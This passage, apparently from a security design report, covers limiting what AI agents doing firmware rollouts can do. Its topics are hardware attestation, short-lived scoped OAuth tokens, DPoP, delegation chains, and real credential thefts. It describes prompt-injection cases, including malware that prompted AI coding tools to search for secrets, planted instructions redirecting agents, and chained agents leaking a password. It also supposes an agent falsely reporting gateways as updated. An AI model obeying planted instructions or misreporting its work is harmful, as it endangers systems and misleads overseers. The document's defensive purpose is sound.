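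Revocation matters because manufacturers used to install attestation keys in phones at the factory, and some of those keys have leaked. An agent with a leaked key could make its own signing key look like one from a genuine phone. Google typically revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak. The German interior ministry's *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept*, a design document for a digital identity wallet, warns that this is too slow and that publicly available keys regularly still work. The wallet's designers plan to keep their own blocklist. They are unsure how far to trust Play Integrity, because Google doesn't disclose how it reaches its verdicts.

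Phones that launched with Android 16 or later receive their attestation keys remotely, and Google says the leaks don't affect keys issued this way. Since April 2026, certificates for these keys have used a new root key, while phones with factory keys still use the old one. The gateway company could therefore give its approvers recent phones and reject any attestation under the old root.

Checking the attestation doesn't give the phone a screen independent of its operating system, which some Android phones used to have. Android's *Protected Confirmation* describes a prompt that secure hardware displays and that remains reliable even if an attacker controls the core of the operating system. Johnson explains in *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation* that the feature was expensive for phone makers to maintain and that few app developers adopted it. Johnson acknowledges that the more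 common alternatives are less secure.

Countersign does not back up its signing key, because a copy that the engineer could export would reduce the guarantee from strong to weak. An engineer who loses the phone or wallet has to enrol a new one, so approvers need spares, as they do with hardware tokens.

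## Short-lived credentials and keys the model never holds

After the engineer signs the approval record for version 4.2.1, the rollout agent still has no credential to install it. A credential service, also called the issuer, must first exchange the record for a token that the fleet server accepts.

### From an approval to a token

The issuer first checks that the request comes from the rollout agent. It then checks that the approval record has a valid signature, hasn't expired, and has the same agent, session and action as the request. Finally, it checks that the current policy still allows the installation. If every check passes, the issuer creates a token that limits the action (install), the resources (one image and ten gateways), the audience (the one service that should accept the token) and the time (15 minutes).

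OAuth, the usual standard for giving one program limited access to another, originally described permissions with short labels. A label such as "firmware:write" can't specify an image or a gateway. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, define a more precise form called Rich Authorization Requests, in which named fields describe the permission. Their running example is a payment of €123.50 to one merchant. A token for the ten gateways could look like this, with the hashes and the list of gateways shortened:

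```
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.company.example",
  "aud": "https://fleet.company.example",
  "sub": "engineer-14",
  "act": { "sub": "rollout-agent" },
  "iat": 1796486400,
  "exp": 1796487300,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCO..." },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "https://fleet.company.example/firmware",
    "actions": ["install"],
    "image_sha256": "9f2c41...",
    "gateways": ["GW-0412", "GW-0413", "..."],
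    "approval_record": "51be07..."
  }]
}
```

The first two fields identify the issuer and the audience. The next two name the engineer and the agent acting for them. The times are in seconds, and the token expires 900 seconds after issue. The "cnf" field identifies a key that the sender must hold. The issuer signs the whole token, so nobody can add a gateway to it afterwards.

If the agent's request includes a field the company never defined, such as "force_restart", the issuer must refuse the request instead of ignoring the field. Text must match exactly, so the issuer treats "gw-0412" and "GW-0412" as different gateways.

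Under the standard, a permission that lists two actions and two kinds of data in the common fields covers all four combinations. Applying the same rule to the company's own fields could be dangerous. Suppose six of the ten gateways have one hardware revision and four have another, and each revision needs its own image. A single entry listing both images and all ten gateways would permit 20 installations, half of them with the wrong image. Two entries, one for each revision, would permit only the ten correct installations.

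Lodderstedt and colleagues provide no general way to determine whether one permission is narrower than another, because the answer depends on what the fields mean. The company has to write that comparison itself. Programs also have no standard way to look up which fields a service expects. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes one, along with an error message that lists the missing authorization. The fleet server could return this error to the runtime when an installation needs an approval.

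### Binding the token to a key

So far the token is still a bearer credential. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, fix this with a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP):

1. The program requesting the token creates a key pair and signs a short proof with the private key. It sends the proof and the public key to the issuer.
2. The issuer puts a hash of the public key in the token's "cnf" field.
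3. For each request to the fleet server, the program signs a new proof. It contains a unique identifier, the time, the type of request, the web address and a hash of the token.
4. The fleet server verifies the proof and checks that its key matches the hash in the token. It rejects any proof it has already seen.

A thief who has the token but not the private key can't produce the proof. The fleet server must also reject the token if it arrives without a proof, because a server that doesn't support DPoP would probably accept it as an ordinary bearer token.

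The proof doesn't cover the request body, which would contain the list of gateways. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep the method simple, and rely on the encrypted connection to protect it. The omission matters less in the firmware example because the fleet server compares the body with the gateways listed in the signed token.

DPoP is also weaker against someone who controls the program holding the key. That person can have the program sign proofs dated in the future and use them later on another machine. The standard's example is a bank employee who prepares proofs on an office computer and takes them home. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a random value the server recently issued. But malicious code on the agent's machine can still request new proofs while the program is online, even if secure hardware holds the key.

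The language model should therefore not have access to the token or the key. In the gateway company, the proxy can hold both and attach the token and a proof to each permitted call. A prompt injection could still lead the model to request a harmful action, but it couldn't make the model reveal the token or key, because neither enters its context.

### How the issuer recognises the agent

If the rollout agent proved its identity to the issuer with a stored password, a thief could copy the password and request fresh tokens. With workload identity, a program doesn't need a permanent secret because the platform that runs it issues a short-lived signed statement of its identity. Cloud platforms can do this because they started the program and can identify it.

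A laptop has no such platform. *Delegated authority, running locally* (Culea, 2026) describes a design from the password manager company 1Password in which a trusted application replaces the platform. The application keeps a key in the laptop's secure hardware. When an agent requests an identity, the application uses the operating system to check who signed the agent's code, then issues a statement that lasts ten minutes or less. The issuer combines this statement with the engineer's login to produce a token that names the people and programs involved, like the one above. Each tool call also needs a second token, which lasts about 60 seconds and contains a hash of the call's declared purpose.

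In Culea's example, a coding assistant has a token for opening one pull request and reads a planted instruction to delete the release branch. The service refuses the deletion because nobody issued a token for it. The refusal seems to depend mainly on the token's narrow permission. In the design's sequence diagram, the agent submits the purpose, so a manipulated agent could declare a new purpose and request another token. Culea acknowledges that the hash proves only what the agent declared. The design is also more a goal than a product, although 1Password has built parts of it into a tool for Anthropic's Claude.

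Once tokens are easy to issue, the agent can get one for each task and doesn't need standing permission. Security engineers call this just-in-time privilege. In a blog post that New Business reprinted, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to use temporary credentials and revoke elevated access when a task ends. If the gateway company updates firmware once a month and each rollout takes two hours, a credential that can install firmware exists about 0.3% of the time.

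### What a stolen token is worth

Let L be a token's lifetime. If a thief copies it at a random moment t, the remaining life is L − t, and its average is:

(1/L) ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L/2

A 90-day token stolen at a random moment in its lifetime works for another 45 days on average, 8,640 times as long as the 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute token. The difference is even greater if the thief needs time to find and use the token. After a one-day delay, the 90-day token still works with a probability of about 99%, while the 15-minute token has always expired.

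The assumption that a token is stolen at a random moment is often too optimistic. Malicious software waiting on a build server can copy each token as it arrives and have the full 15 minutes to use it. An agent that misuses its own token doesn't need to steal it, so it can start at once.

The damage also depends on what the token permits. If it covers G gateways, the fleet server can start r installations a second and T seconds remain, then:

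gateways affected ≤ min(G, r × T)

At 25 installations a second, a thief whose stolen credential had 7.5 minutes left could reach all 10,000 gateways. Cutting the remaining time to one minute would still leave 1,500 at risk. With the token above, the thief could install only the image the engineer approved, on at most ten gateways, however much time remained. The company needs to limit both the token's scope and its lifetime, because a narrow token that lasted a year could be used to reinstall 4.2.1 long after the engineers had found a fault in it.

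### Credential thefts in 2025 and 2026

On 26 August 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in an automated workflow of Nx, a software build tool installed about six million times a week. They stole the token that Nx used to publish on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the project's own account, says that malicious versions stayed online for four hours. These versions lacked Nx's usual signed evidence of where a package was built, but npm didn't require it, so people could still install them.

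The malicious versions searched developers' computers for credentials and uploaded them to public code repositories. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) counts 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of those repositories. (Its summary calls these 1,079 computers, which is accurate only if each computer produced one repository.) GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, tested the secrets and found that about half still worked. On 28 August the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, which they could not have done if the tokens had expired after 15 minutes.

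The malware also prompted AI coding tools on the infected machines to look for secrets. It tried this on 366 systems, and 95 of them, about a quarter, produced the requested file. GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to the tools refusing.

Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals npm tokens and uses them to publish infected versions of the victim's packages, appeared the next month. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports more than 500 compromised packages. NCSC New Zealand's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) describes a second version that hit almost 500 in November. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) traces a further campaign, which began spreading on 4 August 2026, to the maintainer of one popular package. The maintainer's stolen credentials also worked for every other package they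 could publish. A separate token for each package would have slowed the worm.

The most important case for the gateway company is TanStack, a collection of web development packages, because its developers had already replaced long-lived tokens. For each release, their build system proved its identity to npm and received a short-lived token. They also used two-factor login and signed build evidence, according to Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud Compromises the TanStack Ecosystem*. In May 2026, the attackers ran code inside the build system and took a fresh token from its memory. Debian's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) records 84 malicious versions of 42 packages published in about six minutes. The malicious versions carried valid build evidence because they came from the real build system.

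Six minutes is well within the life of a 15-minute token, so only a very short lifetime could have helped. Nx also moved to short-lived publishing tokens after its attack, but it now requires a person to approve each release with a second factor too. That step would have given TanStack's maintainers a chance to notice releases they hadn't planned. Microsoft's *CHAINDROP supply chain compromise* found that the August 2026 worm could also publish through short-lived tokens, and it recommends that software producers review their workflow approvals.

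### Static keys in agent tools

Many agents reach other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools. An MCP server, the program that gives the agent access to a particular service, usually needs a credential for that service. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that most of these servers read their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, which often come from a configuration file on the user's computer. The official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab worked this way.

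*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) gives the most widely quoted figures. Of the open-source servers studied, 88% needed credentials, 53% used static keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. These are rough estimates, because a language model classified the servers from their documentation, not their code, and put 26.4% in an "unknown" category. About 30% of the 5,205 repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages probably describe fewer than 4,000 servers. Skverer's employer, Astrix, also sells a product that addresses the problem. Static keys would still be far more common than OAuth unless nearly all the unknown servers used OAuth and many of the other servers were misclassified.

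Static keys also leak. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) counts 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, including 24,008 in MCP configuration files. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) adds that only 2,117 of the latter (8.8%) were valid, but that is still many working credentials that anyone could copy. The same article attributes the leaks to setup guides that tell users to put keys in configuration files.

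### Expiry and revocation

Expiry ends a thief's access even if nobody notices the theft. Revocation can end it earlier, but someone has to detect the problem, find the right credential and cancel it. Of the secrets that were valid when GitGuardian found them in 2022, 64% still worked four years later. The company's suggested explanation is that teams avoid replacing old keys because doing so might interrupt a running system.

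Revocation also takes time to reach every service. The fleet server can verify a signed token by itself, which is fast and works while the issuer is offline, but this check doesn't show whether the issuer has cancelled the token. The server could check every request with the issuer, but each installation would depend on the issuer being available. Culea proposes sending cancellations to services as they happen and relying on the token's expiry if a message doesn't arrive. For firmware, the fleet server could check with the issuer before each batch of installations, since a delay of a few seconds matters little there.

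Microsoft found that the August worm tries to install a program that monitors a stolen GitHub token and runs destructive code if someone revokes it. A company that finds this malware should therefore disconnect the infected computer before revoking its credentials from a clean computer.

### Renewal and outages

Updating the other 9,990 gateways takes longer than 15 minutes. A six-hour rollout needs 36 tokens if the proxy renews its token every ten minutes. If the two approvers had to confirm each one, they would learn to approve without reading.

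OAuth's usual solution is a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. Culea doesn't allow refresh tokens for agents on laptops, because they are the kind of lasting secret that thieves look for. Instead, the proxy can present the approval record again. Each time, the issuer checks that the record hasn't expired, that nobody has cancelled it and that the policy still permits the update. It then issues a token for only the gateways that haven't been updated yet.

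An attacker who controls the proxy can renew tokens in the same way, so their access can last for the six hours of the approval rather than the 15 minutes of a single token. The approval record should therefore expire soon after the planned end of the rollout.

If the proxy renews with five minutes left on the old token, an issuer outage of less than five minutes has no effect. In a longer outage, the fleet server should start no new installations and let the current ones finish. A second issuer on separate hardware is a safer backup than a permanent password, which would provide a way around the gate, as the old administrator password did.

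### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator combines most of these measures with human approval. It has not been built yet, and its security analysis is an informal argument.

The design treats the agent, including every program it starts, as untrusted. The runtime launches the agent and controls its network connections. A third program, the authenticator, runs with separate privileges and is the only one of the three that can use the keys:

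| Key | Where it is | What it does | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | The engineer's own passkey device | Signs mandates and approvals | Long-lived |
| Identity key | The authenticator's secure hardware | Identifies the authenticator | As long as the device or cloud environment |
| Agent credential key | The same hardware, one for each agent and service | Signs the agent's requests to that service | Until the mandate ends on a laptop, one task in the cloud |
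| Evidence key | The same hardware | Signs the log | Replaced at intervals |

The runtime also reads the service's address, or origin, from the live encrypted connection and supplies it, as a browser does for passkeys. If a planted instruction sends the rollout agent to a copy of the fleet server, the authenticator has no key for that address and can't sign in.

Before the agent can use a key, a human has to sign a mandate, a statement of what the agent may do, on which services and until when. A mandate for the rollout agent might allow it to read diagnostics and install firmware on the fleet server until Friday, with fresh approval for every installation. The mandate also identifies the agent's key, sets a minimum level of hardware protection, and states whether the agent may pass part of its authority to another agent. The engineer signs it with a passkey, using the mandate's hash as the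 challenge, so existing devices need no changes.

To install version 4.2.1, the agent would go through these steps:

1. The fleet server sends a fresh challenge.
2. The authenticator checks that the mandate covers the service and the action and hasn't expired.
3. Because installation is on the list of actions that need fresh approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the engineer's device. The engineer signs a hash of the exact request.
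4. The authenticator signs the request, which includes the origin, the challenge, the action, the mandate's hash and a counter.
5. The fleet server checks all of these and the engineer's signature, then issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key through DPoP.

Reading a diagnostic log does not require the third step. The engineer can approve from another device, so the procedure is the same whether the agent runs on a laptop or in the cloud.

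The fleet server also learns how well the hardware protects the keys. Instead of interpreting each manufacturer's attestation, it receives one of four assurance levels:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Keys in software |
| AL1 | The operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or only a cloud platform's statement of identity |
| AL2 | Keys in dedicated secure hardware, but the agent's software isn't isolated |
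| AL3 | Keys in a protected environment that also isolates and measures the software |

A policy could then require AL2 and human approval for any firmware update. A laptop would typically reach AL2. The level describes how well the keys and software are protected, not how good the agent's decisions are, so an agent at AL3 can still follow a planted instruction.

The agent can lose access if its mandate expires, an administrator decides to end it, a hardware check fails or the log has a gap. It can also lose access if a counter fails to increase, which Ganesan treats as evidence that the key was copied. Requests arriving out of order can cause the same counter failure, so a rollout agent that sends many at once might lose its credential halfway through an update.

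Ganesan compares the design with five real incidents and concludes that it would have blocked three and contained the other two. In one of the contained cases, an agent read a malicious bug report and copied private repositories into a public one. A mandate limited to named repositories would have restricted the damage, but the agent could still have copied from a private repository to the public one if the mandate had included both.

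The design is supposed to block Shai-Hulud because the keys don't work from other machines and each release needs human approval. In the TanStack attack, the malicious code was already on a machine where the keys would have worked, so only the human approval requirement would clearly have applied. The authenticator tries to sign only for programs it started itself, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program is requesting a signature, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check. Ganesan excludes such attackers and a compromised identity provider from the analysis.

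That leaves the approver with a lot of responsibility. Ganesan acknowledges that frequent requests could cause approval fatigue and that the design needs user studies. Blind signing is also a risk for both mandates and single approvals.

If a service doesn't support the new protocol, the authenticator can obtain an ordinary token for it and keep the token away from the model. It then rates the connection no higher than AL1, because the token is a bearer credential. The gateway company controls its own fleet server, so it can require Rich Authorization Requests and DPoP there now, without waiting for the rest of the design.

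## Passing limited authority down a chain of agents

At the gateway company, the coordinator receives the task and divides it between the build agent and the rollout agent. The engineer's authority therefore passes through a delegation chain, the sequence of agents between the human and the service that carries out the action. Letting all three agents use the coordinator's token is the easiest setup, but it causes several problems.

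### What goes wrong with a shared token

The coordinator's token has to cover the whole task, from reading source code to installing firmware. If the other agents in the chain can use that token too, they all have the coordinator's authority. A comment planted in the source code could then lead the build agent to install a firmware image, even though its job never involves contacting a gateway.

The fleet server would also log every action under the coordinator's name, so engineers couldn't tell which agent had gone wrong. They also couldn't cut off one agent without stopping the other two.

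Separate tokens fix both problems, but the build agent can still ask the coordinator to install an image, and the coordinator may do so with its own token. This is the confused deputy problem again. To prevent it, the coordinator has to forward the request under the build agent's permissions, so that the fleet server refuses the request.

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) call it an anti-pattern for a tool to forward an agent's token to another service. An attacker who finds a forwarded token in a log file or crash dump could use it to start a new transaction. They recommend exchanging the agent's token for a transaction token, which works only for one transaction with fixed details. If several programs inside the fleet server handle an installation, they could pass each other a transaction token that names the image and the ten gateways.

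*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) is an early proposal for how agents should receive authority. It uses three linked tokens, one identifying the user, one identifying the agent, and one in which the user authorizes that agent to act within stated limits. A service can then check both who is responsible for a request and which program sent it. The paper also proposes translating plain-language instructions into structured permissions, because a service can't reliably enforce a sentence such as "only update the pilot gateways".

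### The subset rule

An agent that passes on authority should never be able to pass on more than it has. A child's actions, resources and expiry must therefore all fall within its parent's. If P is the set of permitted pairs of action and resource, and t is the expiry time, then:

P(child) ⊆ P(parent) and t(child) ≤ t(parent)

The issuer needs to check each action together with the resources it applies to. Suppose the coordinator may read logs from all 10,000 gateways but install firmware on only ten. If the issuer checked the lists of actions and resources separately, it would accept a child that could install firmware on all 10,000, because "install" and "all gateways" both appear in the parent's lists.

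Ganesan applies the rule to mandates in the Agent Authenticator and adds two conditions. A child mandate can't lower the minimum level of hardware protection, and every agent's key needs its own attestation.

For version 4.2.1, the permissions might look like this:

| Agent | Permitted actions and resources | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Read the source code, write 4.2.1 images to storage, read logs from all 10,000 gateways, install 4.2.1 on ten listed gateways | 18:00 |
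| Build agent | Read the source code, write 4.2.1 images to storage | 14:00 |
| Rollout agent | Read logs from the ten gateways, install 4.2.1 on them | 16:30 |

Both children satisfy the rule. The permissions name the version rather than the image's hash because the build agent hasn't compiled the image yet. The approval record adds the hash later, and the rollout agent can't install anything without that record.

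At 15:00 the coordinator reads in a log that an eleventh gateway, GW-0977, has the same networking fault. It asks the issuer for a new token that would let the rollout agent update all eleven. The action is permitted and the expiry is early enough, but the coordinator has no permission to install firmware on GW-0977, so the issuer must refuse. The update may well be a good idea, and the coordinator can propose it to an engineer, who has the authority to allow it.

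The issuer should refuse the whole request rather than issue a token for only ten of the eleven gateways. OAuth lets an issuer grant less than an agent requested if the response states what was granted, but an agent that overlooked that statement could report all eleven gateways as updated.

The rule doesn't limit the agents' combined actions. If the coordinator may restart up to five gateways and gives two agents a limit of five each, neither limit exceeds the coordinator's, but together the agents could restart ten. The fleet server therefore needs to keep a running total for the whole chain, as it does for firmware updates.

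Hardt (2026) argues in *AAuth Protocol* that requiring each agent's authority to be a subset of its caller's would block legitimate chains. In Hardt's example, a flight-booking service calls a payment processor to charge a card, which the traveller's agent could never do directly. AAuth therefore has no subset requirement for such calls. A "person server", which handles consent on the human's behalf, judges each step against the task and the user's intent.

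The example shows that a service needs some authority of its own, but not that an agent should be able to give another agent more authority than it has itself. The fleet server can write to its own database without receiving that permission from the rollout agent. Hardt also allows an AI agent to make the person server's decisions, which would again leave the limit to a model's judgment. For firmware, the company should apply the subset rule between its agents and give each service only the extra permissions its work requires.

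### OAuth token exchange

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes the usual way for a program to use one token to obtain another. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the rollout agent would get a token that makes it indistinguishable from the engineer. With delegation, the token would identify both of them and show that the agent is acting for the engineer.

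For the rollout agent, the exchange would work like this:

1. The proxy sends the issuer the coordinator's token as the "subject token", which identifies the person on whose behalf the agents act. It also sends the rollout agent's identity token as the "actor token". Because the proxy holds both, neither agent sees the other's token.
2. The issuer verifies the two tokens and authenticates the proxy. If the subject token has a "may_act" field, the issuer can use it to check whether the rollout agent may act for this engineer.
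3. The issuer applies the subset rule to the requested permissions.
4. The issuer creates a new token for the fleet server, with the rollout agent as the current actor and the coordinator as an earlier one.
5. The fleet server checks the token's permissions and the current actor.

The part of the token that describes the chain would look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "engineer-14",
  "act": {
    "sub": "rollout-agent",
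    "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
  }
}
```

The standard doesn't require the third step. It defines the fields and messages but leaves permissions to each issuer's policy, so an issuer with a lax policy could exchange a narrow token for a broad one. If the proxy leaves out the actor token, delegation is impossible and the issuer returns an impersonation token, which doesn't record the agent. If the issuer doesn't authenticate the requester, a thief can trade a stolen token for others.

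The inner "act" field records earlier actors for information only. A service must not use it in access decisions, so the fleet server can't refuse a request because the build agent was in the chain. The issuer has to prevent that chain from forming.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard also lacks common rules for preserving, extending or checking a chain across several exchanges, and proposes six ways to do so. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a related gap, the lack of a consistent way to represent actors in different types of token. Both are individual proposals. They matter less to the gateway company, which runs its own issuer, than to a company whose agents call other companies' agents.

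### Tokens that the holder can only narrow

With token exchange, an agent must contact the issuer every time it passes on authority. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) removes that dependence. Any holder of a macaroon, a type of token, can add restrictions to it, called caveats, but nobody can remove them. Macaroons use HMAC, a keyed hash that only someone with the key can compute.

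1. The fleet server picks a secret key K and an identifier m, and computes the first code, s₀ = HMAC(K, m). It gives m and s₀ to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator writes a caveat c₁, such as "install only on these ten gateways", and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁). It gives m, c₁ and s₁ to the rollout agent, but not s₀.
3. The rollout agent can add another caveat in the same way, using s₁ as the key.
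4. The fleet server starts from K, repeats the calculation and compares the final code. It then checks that every caveat is true of the request.

The rollout agent can't remove c₁ because it would need s₀, which it can't work out from s₁. Adding the caveat "install on GW-0977" wouldn't help, because the fleet server requires every caveat to hold. The token's construction therefore enforces the subset rule. But the coordinator still has to write a sensible caveat, and if it forgets, the rollout agent gets all the authority the coordinator had.

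A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the fleet server could issue a macaroon that works only if the rollout agent also presents a statement from the approval gate confirming that an engineer has approved the installation.

Macaroons have some drawbacks for firmware updates. Anyone who obtains a macaroon can use it unless a caveat ties it to a key. The root key K is a shared secret, so any service that can check a macaroon can forge one. Macaroons also don't show which agent added a caveat.

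Later designs, such as Biscuit and UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks), replace the shared secret with public-key signatures. In UCAN, each link in a chain passes on permissions that the receiving service enforces. According to *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), UCAN also requires every participant to use a particular system of decentralised identifiers, which is more than a company with three agents needs.

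### Signed provenance chains

Dalugoda's own design, the Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) protocol, records how an instruction travelled from a human to the agent that carried it out. A token starts with the human's identity, a session number, an expiry time and a description of what the human authorized. The issuer signs these fields. Each time one agent delegates to another, the token gains an entry called a hop, with the agent's name, the time and a short summary of the intended action. The signature on hop n covers everything before it:

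signatureₙ = Sign(key, [root signature, hop₁, …, hopₙ₋₁, new hop])

A service that receives the token checks the version, the expiry, the first signature, the numbering and signatures of the hops, the maximum number of hops and the session. It can do this offline because it needs only the issuer's public key, the session number and the current time. According to Dalugoda, checking a chain of ten hops takes under two milliseconds.

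Dalugoda states that HDP provides "the record, not the enforcement", and none of the seven checks compares the action with what the human authorized. If the engineer authorized an update to ten gateways and the rollout agent updated an eleventh, the token would still be valid. An investigator could later find the discrepancy by comparing the update with the authorization, but the eleventh gateway would already have the new firmware.

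In the current version, the issuer's key signs every hop, so a signature shows that the issuer recorded the hop but not that the named agent produced it. An agent needs that key to add a hop offline, but an agent with the key could also forge the engineer's authorization, so the company would have to run a signing service and keep the key there.

Someone could also remove the last hop undetected because no later signature covers it. Detecting the removal requires another service to track how long the chain should be, as with the company's log. Finally, a manipulated agent can record a genuine hop with a misleading summary.

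The three mechanisms differ mainly in what they can stop:

| Mechanism | Does it keep a child within its parent's limits? | Does it identify the agents? | Is the issuer needed to delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Only if the issuer applies the subset rule | Yes | Yes |
| Macaroons | Yes, for the caveats the service checks | Not by default | No |
| HDP | No, it limits only the expiry, the session and the chain's length | Yes, as recorded by the issuer | Yes, to sign the new hop |

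The gateway company already runs an issuer, so token exchange with the subset rule suits it best. Macaroons would be more useful at a site that often loses its connection to the issuer. HDP could supplement either, but the company's log can already hold the same history.

Whether services should receive the chain at all is also debatable. Hardt removed it from AAuth's tokens because a service can already identify the program calling it but can't evaluate those further up, and because the chain reveals which tools a person uses. The person server keeps the history instead. This makes sense for a traveller dealing with an airline, but inside one company there is little to hide, and an engineer investigating a faulty update would want the whole chain in the fleet server's log.

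### Whether an approval reaches another agent

The approval record for the ten gateways names the rollout agent, so the coordinator and the build agent can't use it. This should be true even if they belong to the same task, because the engineer approved an installation by an agent whose permissions and behaviour they know something about. Another agent may have read different, possibly malicious, text.

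AAuth is more permissive with sub-agents. Once the user consents to a parent agent, its sub-agents work under that consent without a new prompt for each one. A sub-agent has its own identity and key, but its parent must request authorization for it. The person server checks that the sub-agent's identity token names this parent and that the user's consent covers the request. The resulting token works only with the sub-agent's key.

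The two approaches can coexist if the company separates standing permissions from approvals of single actions. The rollout agent could let a helper read logs from the ten gateways, because reading them never needed approval. It couldn't let the helper install 4.2.1 unless the engineer had signed a record that named the helper or expressly allowed delegation.

A different agent or a later expiry requires a new approval, as does a new image or another gateway. In Dalugoda's design, the human issues a new token that refers to the old one, so an auditor can trace how the authorization expanded. This is better than editing the original token, which would make it look as if the engineer had approved everything at the start.

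Kasselman and colleagues specify that a confirmation such as a "yes" typed into the coordinator's chat window isn't sufficient authorization by itself, and that the agent must obtain a verifiable grant from the authorization server. Otherwise, the coordinator could tell the rollout agent that the engineer had agreed without having to prove it.

### How deep the chain may go

The subset rule stops authority from growing as the chain gets longer, but it doesn't limit how many agents share that authority. If the coordinator and each agent below it could create five helpers, three levels of helpers could contain 155 agents (5 + 25 + 125). Each one reads text that could manipulate it, and an instruction's meaning can change at each handover.

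AAuth allows only one level of sub-agents. Its person server rejects requests from a sub-agent, and the provider that issues agent identities must not create a sub-agent of a sub-agent. Longer workflows need separate top-level agents, each with its own grant. HDP lets the human set a maximum number of hops and requires a new authorization once the chain reaches that limit.

One level of delegation is enough for the gateway company, with the build agent and the rollout agent directly under the coordinator. A strict limit on levels might tempt developers to have one agent do the work of several, which would give it more authority than any one job needs. In that case, adding another agent under the coordinator would be better than adding another level.

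### Cancelling a whole chain

If the engineer cancels the coordinator's mandate, the build and rollout agents should lose their authority too. Token exchange doesn't do this automatically. Once the issuer has created the rollout agent's token, the standard doesn't link it to the coordinator's, so cancelling the coordinator's token has no effect on the rollout agent's.

The issuer therefore must record the parent of every token. To cancel a chain, it first marks the coordinator's mandate as cancelled, so nobody can obtain another token under it. It then finds every token descended from that mandate and notifies the services that accept them. If it notified the services first, the coordinator could obtain a new token during the cancellation.

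AAuth's person server keeps records like these and uses them to follow the chain. A service that hasn't received the notice keeps accepting the token until it expires, which can take up to an hour for an ordinary access token and up to 24 hours for an agent's identity token presented directly. Hardt advises anyone who needs immediate termination to issue shorter-lived tokens rather than rely on the notice reaching every service. At the gateway company, tokens last 15 minutes and the fleet server checks with the issuer before each batch, so the delay would be short.

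The fleet server can cancel all macaroons derived from the same original by rejecting the identifier they share. Cancelling only the rollout agent's copy is harder unless the coordinator gave that copy its own identifier in a caveat. HDP has no list of cancelled tokens and relies on expiry, by default after 24 hours. Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes for more sensitive uses, and a firmware update is one of them.

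Revocation should also work up the chain. If the rollout agent behaves suspiciously, the company may want to suspend the coordinator until someone has checked whether it ordered that behavior.

### Permitted steps that are harmful together

The subset rule checks one token at a time, so it can't detect harm that arises from a combination of permissions. Suppose the rollout agent may read diagnostic logs and leave notes for the coordinator, and the build agent may post bug reports on a supplier's public website. A log contains a customer's network password. The rollout agent copies the password into a note, the coordinator forwards the note, and the build agent publishes it. Every agent stayed within its permissions, all of which were within the coordinator's.

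The best protection is to keep access to confidential data and the ability to publish in separate chains. If a task involves confidential logs, the coordinator's mandate shouldn't include publishing, and the subset rule then prevents all the agents below it from publishing. An engineer could file the bug report, or a separate task with no access to the logs could do it.

When a task requires both reading logs and publishing reports, the gate has to check what the whole chain of agents has done. It could give every agent in the task the same task number and block publication once any of them has read a log. This will also block some harmless reports, since the gate can't detect whether the text contains anything from the log. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that monitoring systems correlate events from all the agents and services to detect unexpected sequences of actions. Monitoring is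 less restrictive than blocking, but by the time it raises an alarm, a password from the log may already be public.

### The state of standards in December 2026

Token exchange is a finished standard, but most of the work specific to agents is in drafts, which expire after six months unless their authors update or replace them.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It mostly explains how to combine existing standards instead of inventing a new protocol. Its last individual version, 03, is dated 6 July 2026. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has since adopted the work as draft-ietf-wimse-aims, which replaces the individual draft. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the draft and does not imply agreement on its content.

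AAuth is at version 11, dated 25 September 2026. AAuth and HDP are both still individual drafts, so no working group backs either of them.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) covers access to other organisations' services. An application sends proof of the user's login to the company's identity provider. If company policy allows the access, the provider signs a grant addressed to the other service's issuer, which can issue an access token in return or refuse. This could let the build agent reach an outside code host without a permanent key. But the user doesn't approve the access directly, so the grant can't replace an engineer's approval of a firmware update. The OAuth working group has adopted the draft. Version 04, dated 21 May, was due to expire on 22 November.

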